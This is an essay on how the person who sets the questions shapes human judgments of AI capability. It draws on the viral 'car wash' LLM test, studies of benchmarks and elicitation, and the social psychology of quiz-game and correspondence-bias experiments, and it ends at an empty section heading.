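# How setting the questions affects human judgments of AI capability

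## Who sets the task, who answers and who judges when people test AI?

People find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by giving it tasks. They type questions into a chat window, give the system a standard exam or try to provoke it into doing harm, then judge its ability from the responses. These systems are mainly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply, and the products companies build on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude. People choose the tasks, and the system can only respond. Quiz-game experiments in social psychology, in which one person writes hard questions for another, suggest that this arrangement can distort how people rate each other's knowledge. It is less clear whether it also distorts how people rate AI, and in which direction, and most of the evidence is indirect.

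In one example from early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that a car needed washing and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, and other people began putting the question to their own chatbots. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. Sceptics felt that the failure confirmed their doubts about machine intelligence. One wrote that a model unable to answer this question had no chance of passing the Turing test, the old proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. Defenders said the question was unclear and blamed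 the people who asked it.

A test of an AI involves three roles. The task setter chooses or writes the question. The answerer, here a model, responds to a question it did not choose. An observer, such as a reader on Hacker News, sees the question and the answer but controls neither. The setter is very often also the judge. For example, anyone who poses the car-wash question already knows which answer will count as right, and also decides what a wrong answer means.

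### What the task setter controls

The setter decides the topic, the wording, the answer key (the accepted answers, or the automatic checks that determine what is correct), the number of attempts, when to stop, and which results other people see. The car-wash question illustrates this because several people later tested nearly the same question and made these choices differently.

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model answers correctly. Jo put the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six set-ups. Given the bare question, the model never gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When the prompt also gave facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, the model got it right 6 times in 20. When the prompt instead told the model to write out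 the situation, the task, the action and the result in order, it got it right 17 times. With all these additions plus some background on the user's situation, it got it right all 20 times. These are small samples from one model on one question, so the intermediate figures are rough, but the difference between 0 and 20 is hard to attribute to chance.

How capable a model seems also depends on when the user stops asking questions. After the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo concedes that this follow-up gives away much of the answer, but a user who stops after the first reply won't find out that the model could correct itself.

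Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* has the fullest figures on how the number of attempts affects results. When each model was asked once, 11 of the 53 correctly answered "drive". When each was asked ten times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time. Judging by the single trial would have put Perplexity's Sonar, which passed, above GLM-4.7, which failed, even though Sonar then failed all ten repeats and GLM-4.7 passed six.

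Marking only the final word can also credit a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as Sonar's one success shows. The model recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Jo's first marking program had the opposite fault. It searched replies for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every reply that contained both as ambiguous, so all the set-ups scored 0%, including those in which the model had recommended driving. Jo had to rewrite the marking rules to get usable results.

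Choosing the topic brings an advantage that is easier to miss. People write questions about things they know or have just worked out, and nothing in the exchange obliges them to answer a question from outside that range. The setter's own ignorance is never tested. Wunderlich started from the assumption that any human would instinctively say drive, and then, unusually, checked. The firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said drive, a good deal fewer than Wunderlich had expected. (They had two buttons and no context, so the figure is no ceiling on what people can work out, any more than one hasty reply is a ceiling for a model.)

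Finally, the setter decides what to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports document, among other things, the system version, the task specification, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria. The list covers nearly everything the setter controls, but it has no separate entry for tasks the setter tried and dropped.

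### Chat users, benchmark authors and red-teamers

A chat user sets tasks to get something done, or to find out whether to trust the system with it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how people ask a question, see how the model responds, and infer how it would do on other questions. They then give it the work they think it can do. Users word their questions loosely and leave things out, and this alone changes results. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, and had people answer them by chatting with one of two models. When the researchers entered the full questions directly, the stronger model, GPT-4o, beat the weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average. When people chatted with the models, the gap shrank to less than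 10 points. Because the researchers supplied the questions, the experiment shows what happens when users control the wording, but not when they also choose the topic. It measured how often people ended up with the right answer, not what they came to believe about the model.

A benchmark author wants scores that allow comparison between models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised and often quantitative test on a fixed set of tasks. Its author writes or collects the tasks in advance, sets the correct answers and the answer format, and may never read most of the replies. When Chang and colleagues made models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same models by 21 points on average. The gap fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely.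 Some benchmark authors aim more narrowly to expose a weakness. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a set of 1,145 questions with traps like the one in the car-wash question, using a procedure that kept questions on which a strong model failed (adversarial filtering). The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They state that the set does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use, so the 54.8% should not be read as a measure of common sense in general.

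Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail or do harm. Red-teamers do not try to sample tasks fairly, because one reproducible failure counts as a result, and they can rephrase and retry until they find it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the value of such a test as evidence depends on how well the procedure tells a safe model from an unsafe one, and that an attack's success alone is a poor guide to that. If a model produces working instructions for an attack on a computer network, the red-teamer records a safety failure, even though the model has also displayed a skill. When chat users report a failure,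 they usually mean that the model could not do something.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

A model's performance on one occasion can differ from its capability, which is what it can do under good conditions. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between performance and competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply it to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test by cheating, without knowing the material, or know the material and fail from nerves. A single pass or failure is therefore not enough to establish whether a system has a capacity, a point that *Agentic Large Language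 Models* (2026) also makes. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers apply this caution almost entirely to successes, asking whether a good result was a fluke or a trick but taking a bad result at face value.

In one well-known failure, a language model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that the model receives the word in chunks, for instance "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This is a good explanation, but a determined defender could find a similar one for any failure, so such explanations need support from a second test that removes the supposed obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf report such a case. One team had found that people did better than language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences, but only the people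 had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better.

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into bringing out a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, time and attempts the model is given. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes extra training on the skill in question, better prompts, connections to tools, and scaffolding, which is additional software that helps the model through a task. Even a menu setting can matter. Chris Hay of IBM observed that the models failing the car-wash question were typically small or had the "thinking" option switched off. Because a tester could nearly always have tried harder, a measured score is better read as the minimum the model can do. *How Inference Compute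 Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for which the researchers let models write at greater length and resubmit their answers, presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

Wu and colleagues call the failures on their trap questions a matter of "elicitation, not competence", because the models could often state the relevant common-sense fact once the misleading task was removed. Their evidence doesn't cover all the failures, since they drew the retests from replies in which the model had already noticed the trap and gone along with the request anyway. Replies in which the model carried out the impossible task without mentioning any problem, 31.1% of the total for the best model, are harder to explain as cases where the model knew the fact but didn't use it.

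Published research often leaves these conditions out of its conclusions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is a claim about one testing configuration. From their audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether it was on.

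### What counts as misreading a model

To tell whether someone's opinion of a model is too high or too low, we need a definite estimate from that person and a measured result to compare it with. Vafa and colleagues formalise the estimate as a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person believes the model will answer a given question correctly. We can then compare that number with whether the model does answer correctly. They imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees only correct answers from it and concludes that it can do all mathematics has overestimated it.

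Underestimation works the same way, but whether a judgment is too low depends on the standard used. Suppose somebody concludes from the car-wash exchange that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot work out that a car must be present to be washed. That accurately predicts how the model answers the bare question, which it got right 0 out of 20 times. But it underestimates the model's capability, since the same model got 17 out of 20 right when told to spell out the task first. Benchmark scores alone do not settle such disputes because they do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap".

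Talk of setters misreading models also tends to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The setter misjudges the answerer. Checking this means comparing the setter's estimate of the model with the model's results on tasks that somebody else chose.
- The setter misjudges himself or herself, for example by taking the ease of a self-chosen question for superior ability. Here the setter has to sit questions that somebody else wrote.
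- Observers misjudge both. For this, people who only read the exchange must rate the setter and the answerer, and both must then take a common test.

The car-wash episode doesn't settle any of these claims. Jo and Wunderlich measured what models answered, and Rapidata measured what a crowd of strangers answered, but nobody recorded how able the Mastodon user thought the models were or how the readers' opinions changed. Even if one claim is true, the others may not be. A setter who remembers twenty questions that the model handled well may judge it quite accurately, while readers who see only the twenty-first, which it got wrong, may badly underestimate it.

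## What did the quiz-game experiments find, and who was misled?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied these kinds of misjudgment in people by having them play a quiz game and then rate how much each player knows. In the standard design, the questioner is chosen at random, so questioners as a group know no more than contestants. If one group is consistently rated higher, someone is making a mistake. The experiments included no AI systems, so they apply to AI testing only by analogy.

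### The 1977 experiments

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz reported the first quiz-game experiment in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (1977). They paired university students and randomly assigned one in each pair to be the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions, asked the contestant each one, and said whether the answer was right. In a control condition, questioners asked questions that somebody else had prepared, so they played the same role without drawing on their own knowledge. Afterwards, both players rated their own and each other's general knowledge against that of their fellow students.

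The contestants got about four questions in ten right. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992), a master's thesis that reviews this research and adds an experiment, reports that contestants rated themselves well below average and their questioners well above it. Questioners rated both themselves and their contestants as average. Contestants also thought more highly of questioners who had written the questions than of those in the control condition, who had only asked them. The questioners' own ratings showed no such difference.

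In a second experiment, observers watched accomplices of the researchers re-enact quizzes from both conditions. The observers judged the questioners to have exceptional general knowledge and the contestants to be about average, even though the contestants missed most of the questions. The gap they saw between the two players therefore came entirely from overrating the questioner. The observers didn't mark the contestants down, probably because they had heard the questions too and noticed that they didn't know the answers either.

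So the game misled the contestants and the observers, but apparently not the questioners, who gave the most accurate ratings of the three. A short retelling can miss this difference by concluding that "people" overrate whoever asks the questions.

Ross and colleagues explained the result by what each role reveals about a person's knowledge. A questioner picks ten facts that other people probably don't know and, like any task setter, never has to reveal the gaps in his or her own knowledge. The contestant can't hide gaps this way, and ten fairly hard questions from someone else are a reasonably fair sample of what he or she can answer. The questioner therefore has a role-conferred advantage, meaning that he or she makes a better showing because of the role and not because of greater knowledge. Ross and colleagues saw the same advantage in classrooms, where a teacher can display knowledge and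 hide deficiencies while the student has no similar opportunity.

Failing to allow for such an advantage is one form of correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's traits and give too little weight to the situation. The idea predates the quiz game. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. Even when the students knew that the writer had been assigned a side, they tended to think the essay reflected the writer's real opinion. Ross later called the general tendency the "fundamental attribution error". Russell prefers the milder word "bias", because an error is a departure from an accepted right answer and many of these studies don't have one. The quiz game does have one for groups, because roles were assigned at random, but it doesn't show whether a particular questioner knew more than a particular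 contestant.

### Later versions of the game

A Belgian team published three further experiments in 2020 that found the same basic pattern. In all three, contestants rated the questioner as more competent than themselves, while questioners saw no such difference. Observers, who took part in the second and third experiments, agreed with the contestants. In the first, which used 30 pairs of psychology students, questioners chose ten questions from a list of thirty instead of writing their own. This is closer to what people do when they try out a model on puzzles they have found online. But because every questioner chose questions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing them from the effect of being the one who asks.

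Sumpton and Gregson (1981), as summarised by Russell, tested how far the questioner's good reputation extends. They found the usual gap between the two players when they asked for ratings of general knowledge, but almost identical ratings when they asked about areas the quiz had not covered. They concluded that the 1977 result was an artefact of the method. That seems too strong, because they did reproduce the original gap. Their finding does suggest that raters were mostly describing the quiz they had just seen, rather than judging the questioner to be cleverer all round.

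*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (Gibbins and Walker, 1996) reports a similar limit. In this Australian study, the effect appeared when players rated how each of them had done in the past, but not when they predicted how each would do in future. People deciding whom to rely on need predictions, so an effect confined to ratings of past performance would matter much less in practice.

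If the questioner's advantage comes from having supplied the questions, it should shrink when people learn that the questions came from elsewhere. Davies (1985) found that it did, but how much depended on when they learned this. Participants who heard before the quiz that the experimenter had supplied the questions showed no bias. Those who heard only afterwards still favoured the questioner, though less strongly than people who believed the questioner had written the questions, apparently because they kept an impression they had formed during the game.

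Hui and Ip (1989) found the impression even harder to correct. Telling people afterwards that the questions were not the questioner's own made no difference. Having contestants write some questions themselves as a warm-up, which might have shown them how easy it is to stump somebody, didn't help either. The effect shrank only when people were told that the contestant had beaten the questioner in a later written quiz that both took.

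In a single experiment, Russell varied both who supplied the questions and how well the contestant did. A hundred psychology students in New Zealand each watched one of four videos in which two women played the game. Half the students saw the questioner spend ten minutes writing the questions, and half saw the experimenter hand them to her. The contestant got either four or six of the ten questions right, and the questions were the same in every video. Afterwards 81 of the students rated the general knowledge of both women on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the average first-year student at their university.

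| Who seemed to have written the questions | Correct answers | Rating of questioner | Rating of contestant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 4 of 10 | 66.7 | 45.2 | 21.5 |
| Questioner | 6 of 10 | 75.2 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| Experimenter | 4 of 10 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 12.5 |
| Experimenter | 6 of 10 | 54.7 | 55.5 | −0.8 |

The gap closed only when the experimenter supplied the questions and the contestant got six right, and Russell concluded that both conditions were needed to remove the bias. But the questioner's rating depended mainly on whether she seemed to have written the questions, while the contestant's mostly followed her own score. When the questioner did not seem to have written them, viewers rated her close to 50, whatever the contestant's score. The contestant's rating averaged 42 when she got four right and 59 when she got six. The gap of 12.5 in the third row therefore remains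 because viewers rated the contestant low; they were no longer overrating the questioner.

Of the 19 students who left out at least one rating, 17 had watched a video in which the experimenter supplied the questions. Many of them presumably realized that a woman reading somebody else's questions had shown nothing about her own knowledge. Without these students, the last two rows include only 14 and 19 people, so the exact figures there deserve less weight than the pattern.

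### Were the questioners really undeceived?

The questioners' even-handed ratings may not reflect what they believed, because they had just watched the other person struggle and it would have been rude to claim to be cleverer. Gibbins and Walker propose that modesty explains much of the effect, with contestants politely praising the questioner and playing themselves down, and questioners declining to boast. Part of their evidence is that the effect disappeared in predictions of future performance, which suggests that the players had not formed a lasting belief that one of them knew more.

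The Belgian experiments offer some support. The researchers also asked about warmth, which covers traits such as friendliness and likeability. Questioners generally rated the contestant as warmer than themselves. Contestants did not claim to be the nicer person, though doing so might have consoled them for looking less competent. The researchers concluded that both players were reluctant to say anything in their own favour.

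Weak evidence from one classroom exercise suggests that questioners can also be misled by their own role. In *Who's Smarter?*, Livingston (2016) describes a version of the quiz game in which students each brought seven trivia questions and played in groups of three. Observers saw the largest difference between the players, but questioners also rated themselves as better informed than the contestants. Contestants were impressed by the questioners even though they knew the questions might have come straight from the internet. Livingston calls the design deeply flawed, and because the students chose their own roles, the more confident ones may have volunteered to ask the questions.

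Modesty cannot explain the observers' ratings, because observers are rating two other people and have no reputation of their own at stake. In 1977 they still rated the questioner as exceptional. The evidence that observers overrate questioners is therefore stronger than the evidence that questioners recognize their own advantage. If modesty lowered the questioners' ratings, those ratings might differ when the contestant is a machine, because people may feel less need to be polite about beating it at a quiz, but none of these experiments tested that.

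### Do observers reason badly?

Some psychologists argue that the observers judged reasonably. Block and Funder (1986) point out that better performance usually indicates greater ability, and that people who recognise this are using a sound social skill. The questioners had, after all, produced ten difficult questions at short notice. In the 1977 study, women happened to write much harder questions than men, their contestants answered fewer of them, and the gap in the ratings was larger. One would expect this if raters were responding to the difficulty of the questions as well as to who asked them.

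Among the 50 of Russell's viewers who thought the questioner had written the questions, 27 said the quiz was useful for judging her knowledge. They mentioned the difficulty of the questions and the range of topics, and nine said that preparing ten intelligent questions in ten minutes was itself a sign of intelligence. Among the 50 who knew that the experimenter had supplied the questions, only one found the quiz useful for judging her knowledge. So viewers were not simply assuming that whoever holds the answers must be clever. But one result fits poorly with the idea that they judged the questioner by the difficulty of her questions. When the contestant got six right instead of four, the questions should have looked easier, yet viewers rated the questioner higher, at 75 instead of 67.

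Another objection is that the experiment's design tends to push participants toward the biased answer. Participants watch a quiz and then must estimate how much the players know. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) argued that people in this position assume an experimenter would not give them worthless information, just as a listener assumes a speaker's remarks are relevant. The right response would be to ignore the quiz and rate both players as average, which can feel like refusing to do the task. In an essay study by Miller and colleagues (1984), 63% of the participants who knew the writer had no choice of side said the essay was useless for judging the writer's real attitude. As a group, these participants still drew conclusions from it.

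This objection probably explains part of the effect, but Russell's data suggest it does not explain all of it. The consent form told students they could decline to answer any question. A third of them left ratings blank when the experimenter had supplied the quiz questions, but only two of 50 did when the questioner had written them. In that condition, 23 students said the quiz was not useful for judging the questioner, ten of them because she had drawn the questions from her own knowledge and most people could come up with ten hard ones. The 23 still rated her above average, at 59 when the contestant got four right and 70 when the contestant got six. Recognising that the evidence was poor lowered their ratings, but not as far as 50.

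Walker, Christenfeld and Vul (2019), in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, defend the observers most directly. They distinguish two explanations of the 1977 result. Observers might reason badly by ignoring what each role makes possible, or they might allow for the roles without bias but know only roughly how large the questioner's advantage is. In the second case, they would be like someone who knows that a cyclist had a tailwind but misjudges her fitness because they guess the wind's strength wrongly, not because their logic is faulty. From five studies, Walker and colleagues conclude that observers' judgments fit the second explanation and that observers are "surprisingly well calibrated" about the effects of the roles.

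Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, give the mathematics behind this kind of argument, using essay studies like the one about Castro. They start from the premise that situations rarely force behaviour completely. In one study they cite, fewer than 70% of students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If some people refuse, agreeing gives us a little information about the person who agrees.

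They illustrate the model with a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a stern attendant looks on. Let *a* be the probability that the visitor donates, *d* the strength of the visitor's own inclination and *s* the pressure of the situation. The model adds the last two together on a scale of log odds:

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

With no attendant present, *s* is 0, and a fairly generous visitor (*d* = 1) donates 73% of the time, while a fairly mean one (*d* = −1) donates 27%. If an attendant adds pressure of *s* = 1.5, these probabilities rise to 92% and 62%. Now suppose that half of all visitors are of each kind, and that someone donates. If nobody was watching, the chance that the visitor is generous is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If the attendant was watching, it is 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.62), or about 60%. The attendant's presence makes the donation weaker evidence of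 generosity, but still evidence, so an observer who raises the estimated chance that the visitor is generous from 50% to 60% has made no error.

The quiz game differs from this example in one important way. Questioners who write their own questions almost always know the answers, however much or little they know in general, so observers should infer nothing from the fact that they do. But the difficulty and range of the questions vary between questioners, and observers can reasonably learn something from that. Observers therefore go wrong if they misjudge how much the difficulty of ten questions reveals about the person who wrote them.

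Random assignment gives Ross's side a good reply. An observer who allowed correctly for the questioner's advantage would rate some questioners above average and others below, depending on how impressive their questions were. Over many quizzes, though, the mean rating would be average, because the researchers chose the questioners by lot and they are, as a group, average. The observers' ratings in 1977 did not fit this pattern. Unless the re-enacted quizzes happened to feature unusually knowledgeable questioners, the observers must have allowed too little for the role, however they reasoned.

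Walker and colleagues partly concede this with the explanation they favour, since an imperfect estimate of the advantage is still a mistake. Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018) describe the original result similarly in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, writing that observers "insufficiently discount" the difficulty of answering questions drawn from another person's private knowledge. So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how large the shortfall is and whether it counts as a flaw in reasoning. A gap as large as the one in 1977 is hard to reconcile with very good calibration, but even a careful reasoner will produce some gap after underestimating how easy it is to write questions that other people can't answer.

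Gawronski, who wrote about inferences from role-bound behaviour in 2003, holds a position somewhere between the two. According to Walker, Smith and Vul's summary of Gawronski's 2004 account, people have accurate theories about how situations affect behaviour but systematically misapply them. The students who called Russell's quiz useless and then rated the questioner at 59 or 70 would fit this account.

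Evidence from outside the quiz game suggests that the bias has practical consequences. Scopelliti and colleagues built a questionnaire that measures how much people neglect outside pressures when explaining what others do. Scores predicted how well people corrected for the difficulty of a job when evaluating performance, and when selecting personnel in tasks that rewarded accurate choices. Politeness to the experimenter is unlikely to explain mistakes that cost participants money. People also differed in how prone they were to the bias, so a group's average rating may combine observers who allow for the role quite well with others who hardly allow for it.

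Ross later gave the label "truly fundamental" to a different error, people's illusion that they see things more objectively than others do. He did so in *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error*, an essay looking back on a career that began with work on role-conferred advantages. The quiz game's questioners, who rated themselves as average, are not an obvious example of this illusion.

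### What the result predicts when a model answers

When a language model takes the contestant's place, the clearest prediction is that people who read a set of very hard questions and the model's failed answers will overestimate how much the question writers know. The effect should be strongest when readers cannot answer the questions themselves, as with a benchmark of specialist science problems. It should be weak for something like the car-wash question, because anyone who spots the catch can see that writing it took no rare knowledge.

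The results do not imply that these readers will underrate the model. Observers in 1977 thought that contestants who had missed six questions out of ten were about average. Russell's viewers marked the contestant down for a low score whether or not the questioner had written the questions. Readers who think poorly of a model because it scored badly on a deliberately hard test may be making too little allowance for the test's difficulty, which is a different mistake from overrating its author. Comparing the model with the human who wrote the test is also less clear than comparing two students. The human and the model were not assigned their roles at random, so there is no reason to expect them to know equally much, and an observer who rates one above the other may be right.

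The experiments give even less reason to expect that question setters underrate the models they test. In 1977, only the contestants themselves clearly rated the contestants too low. The questioners judged the contestants to be average, despite having just watched them fail most of the questions.

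## Do people allow for their own control over the questions?

In the quiz game, questioners rated contestants as average even after watching them miss most of the questions, so they seemed to allow for having set a hard test. Related experiments give more reason to doubt that people do this. In those experiments, one person dictated another's words, picked the questions for an interview or conducted an interview whose answers were meaningless. People tended to take the answers at face value, even when they knew or could have worked out that the answerer's character had not produced them. However, some of the experiments recorded only what listeners thought, so they provide weaker evidence about the person asking.

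### Judging someone whose words you chose

Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones ran the most direct test in 1986. They studied "perceiver-induced constraint", in which the person judging someone's behaviour is also constraining it. Each participant asked a partner political questions and signalled whether the partner should read out a liberal or a conservative answer. As Russell notes, the experimenters had written the answers, so the partner contributed no opinions. Participants still tended to conclude that the partner believed the answers that they themselves had chosen.

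Readers of the assigned Castro essays had drawn the same kind of conclusion, but they had a better excuse, because they might have misjudged how hard an absent instructor had pressed the writer. Gilbert and Jones's participants had given the instruction themselves moments earlier.

Gilbert and Malone's (1995) review, also called *The Correspondence Bias*, lists four reasons people attribute constrained behaviour to character. They may not know about the constraint, or may misjudge how strongly it affects most people. They may see the behaviour as more extreme than it was because they expected it. Or they may judge the person first and not fully correct that judgment. Someone who gave the signal almost certainly knew about the constraint, so incomplete correction seems a more likely explanation.

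A later experiment shows how corrections can fail. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) had people watch a silent video of a nervous-looking woman talking to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics, which were either embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, or dull, such as her hobbies. Viewers with nothing else to do allowed for the topics and rated her as less anxious by nature when they were embarrassing. Viewers who had to memorise words while watching did not, even when the words were the topics that could explain her nervousness. People taking part in a conversation may have the same trouble because, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, they are almost always doing several things at once. An interviewer, for example, has to listen while thinking of the next question.

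Walker and colleagues count Gilbert and Jones's result among the many replications of the essay finding, but their defence of such inferences works only if people have some real chance of resisting. In their museum example, if the attendant's pressure rises from *s* = 1.5 to *s* = 4, about 99% of generous visitors and 95% of mean ones donate, so a donation should raise the estimated chance that a visitor is generous only from 50% to 51%. Reading out a prepared answer on request is probably closer to the high-pressure case. Participants could defend their conclusions only if they thought a partner who disagreed would quite often have refused.

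People can also ignore their own influence without much harm. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a night manager at an inner-city convenience store whose job makes him distrustful. A customer who thinks he is distrustful by nature will still predict his behaviour well, because the customer only meets him at the store. Gilbert and Malone add that this applies especially when the person judging imposes the constraint. An employer who shouts may think the staff are timid by nature, and will still be right about how they behave when the employer is there.

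Participants in the 1986 study may have partly allowed for their control. The study found a difference between judgments of partners who read different answers, and such a difference can remain even after people make a large allowance. In the Castro study, readers drew much weaker conclusions from assigned essays than from freely written ones. Gilbert and Jones asked about opinions rather than ability, and people may find it easier to allow for their influence when judging ability.

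### Choosing questions that fit a hypothesis

Most people who ask questions don't dictate the answers, but they can still affect them by what they ask about. *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) describes a study in which 58 female students were given a description of a typical extravert or introvert. To find out whether a stranger fitted the description, each student chose 12 questions to ask from a list of 26. Eleven of the 26 were questions that people would normally ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten suited a known introvert, such as what the person disliked about loud parties. The other five were neutral.

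Students testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and students testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. Telling students that a personality test had already classified the stranger made no noticeable difference.

Snyder and Swann then tried to stop students from favoring questions that fit the trait they were testing for. They told 30 more students, all testing for extraversion, that either 7 or 23 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extraverts. The students understood what this implied about the stranger, but both groups chose much the same questions. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions didn't help either. Only two of the 30 students who competed for the money planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

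In another investigation, 40 pairs of students actually held the interviews. Twelve judges then listened to six answers from each interviewee, without hearing the questions or knowing what the interviewer was testing. They rated the interviewees whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. Across all ten traits rated, the reported statistics imply a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. There were only 20 interviews of each kind, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

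The interviewers' choice of questions had therefore changed what the interviewees revealed about themselves. Snyder and Swann did not measure what the interviewers concluded, but they cite Swann's doctoral research as evidence that people regard their hypotheses as confirmed after such conversations.

A later criticism is that the list gave students little chance to ask a good question. They had to pick 12 questions and only five were neutral, so at least seven of their choices presupposed a trait. Trope and Bassok (1982) offered people questions that differed in how diagnostic they were, meaning how differently the two types of person would answer. "Do you enjoy large parties?" is fairly diagnostic, but asking how to liven up a party is less so, because almost anyone can suggest a way. People mostly preferred the more diagnostic questions. Swann and Giuliano (1987) took a middle position,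 concluding that people have a fairly pervasive tendency to seek support for their beliefs about others, but that its form and consequences depend on the circumstances.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers supplied the questions. People who prefer diagnostic questions when choosing from a list may not be able to come up with them on their own.

### Leading questions and the fishbowl

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, went back to the 40 interviews from Snyder and Swann's study. About half the time, the interviewer was probing for a trait that the interviewee had, and otherwise for one that the interviewee lacked. Whether the interviewee had the trait made little difference to the answers, and overall, interviewees accepted the premise of the question 97% of the time. Their acceptance was therefore almost no evidence of what they were like.

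The interviewees may have been telling the truth, since most people have been outgoing on some occasions and shy on others, and can describe either when asked. Swann and colleagues attribute the interviewees' compliance to the ordinary rules of conversation, in which a cooperative person gives the information asked for.

In the first of two new experiments, 155 male students formed an impression of a woman in a recorded interview. Each woman had answered both a set of extrovert questions and a set of introvert questions, so the same women appeared on both kinds of tape. Some students heard only the questions, some only the answers and some both. Another 34 heard no tape and got only a few background facts. All rated how extroverted the woman was on a scale from 1 to 7.

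The students who heard no tape gave the woman an average rating of 4.40. Those who heard both the questions and her answers gave her 5.25 after the extrovert questions and 3.66 after the introvert ones. Students who heard only the questions gave similar ratings, 4.98 and 3.77. Apparently they assumed that the interviewer had grounds for her questions. In the same way, someone who overhears a judge ask a man why he assaulted his teacher will probably believe that he did it.

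Students who heard only the questions noticed that they were biased, and rated the bias at 5.24 on a seven-point scale. Those who also heard the answers rated it at 4.38, and saw no more bias than students who had heard no interview. The answers seemed to distract them from the questions.

The second experiment tested whether people would correct their impressions if they knew the interviewer had no grounds for her questions. The researchers told half of 198 male students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn her set of questions at random from a fishbowl. They told the other half nothing about where the questions came from.

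| What students learned about the questions | What they heard | Rating after introvert questions | Rating after extrovert questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions only | 3.74 | 5.05 | 1.31 |
| Nothing | Answers only | 3.63 | 4.81 | 1.18 |
| Nothing | Both | 3.95 | 5.17 | 1.22 |
| Drawn from a fishbowl | Questions only | 4.12 | 4.10 | −0.02 |
| Drawn from a fishbowl | Answers only | 3.87 | 4.89 | 1.02 |
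| Drawn from a fishbowl | Both | 3.81 | 4.76 | 0.95 |

The fishbowl story removed the effect of hearing only the questions. It did little to change the impressions of students who heard the answers, even though 93 of the 99 who heard the story accepted that the interviewer had picked her questions at random. They knew that chance had decided whether the woman would talk about lively parties or feeling left out, but they still treated what she said as typical of her.

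Russell's quiz-game viewers reacted in much the same way. In both cases, learning where the questions came from corrected what people inferred from the questions much more than what they inferred from the answers.

The judges in the leading-question experiments were listeners, so the results only partly apply to interviewers. An interviewer knows whether she had any grounds for a question, so having asked it should not mislead her. But she hears the same answers as everybody else, and those could still mislead her. Even the people answering can be misled. Swann and colleagues report that people who had answered introvert questions later described themselves as more introverted than people who had answered extrovert ones, although the effect disappeared within several days.

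### Interviews with random answers

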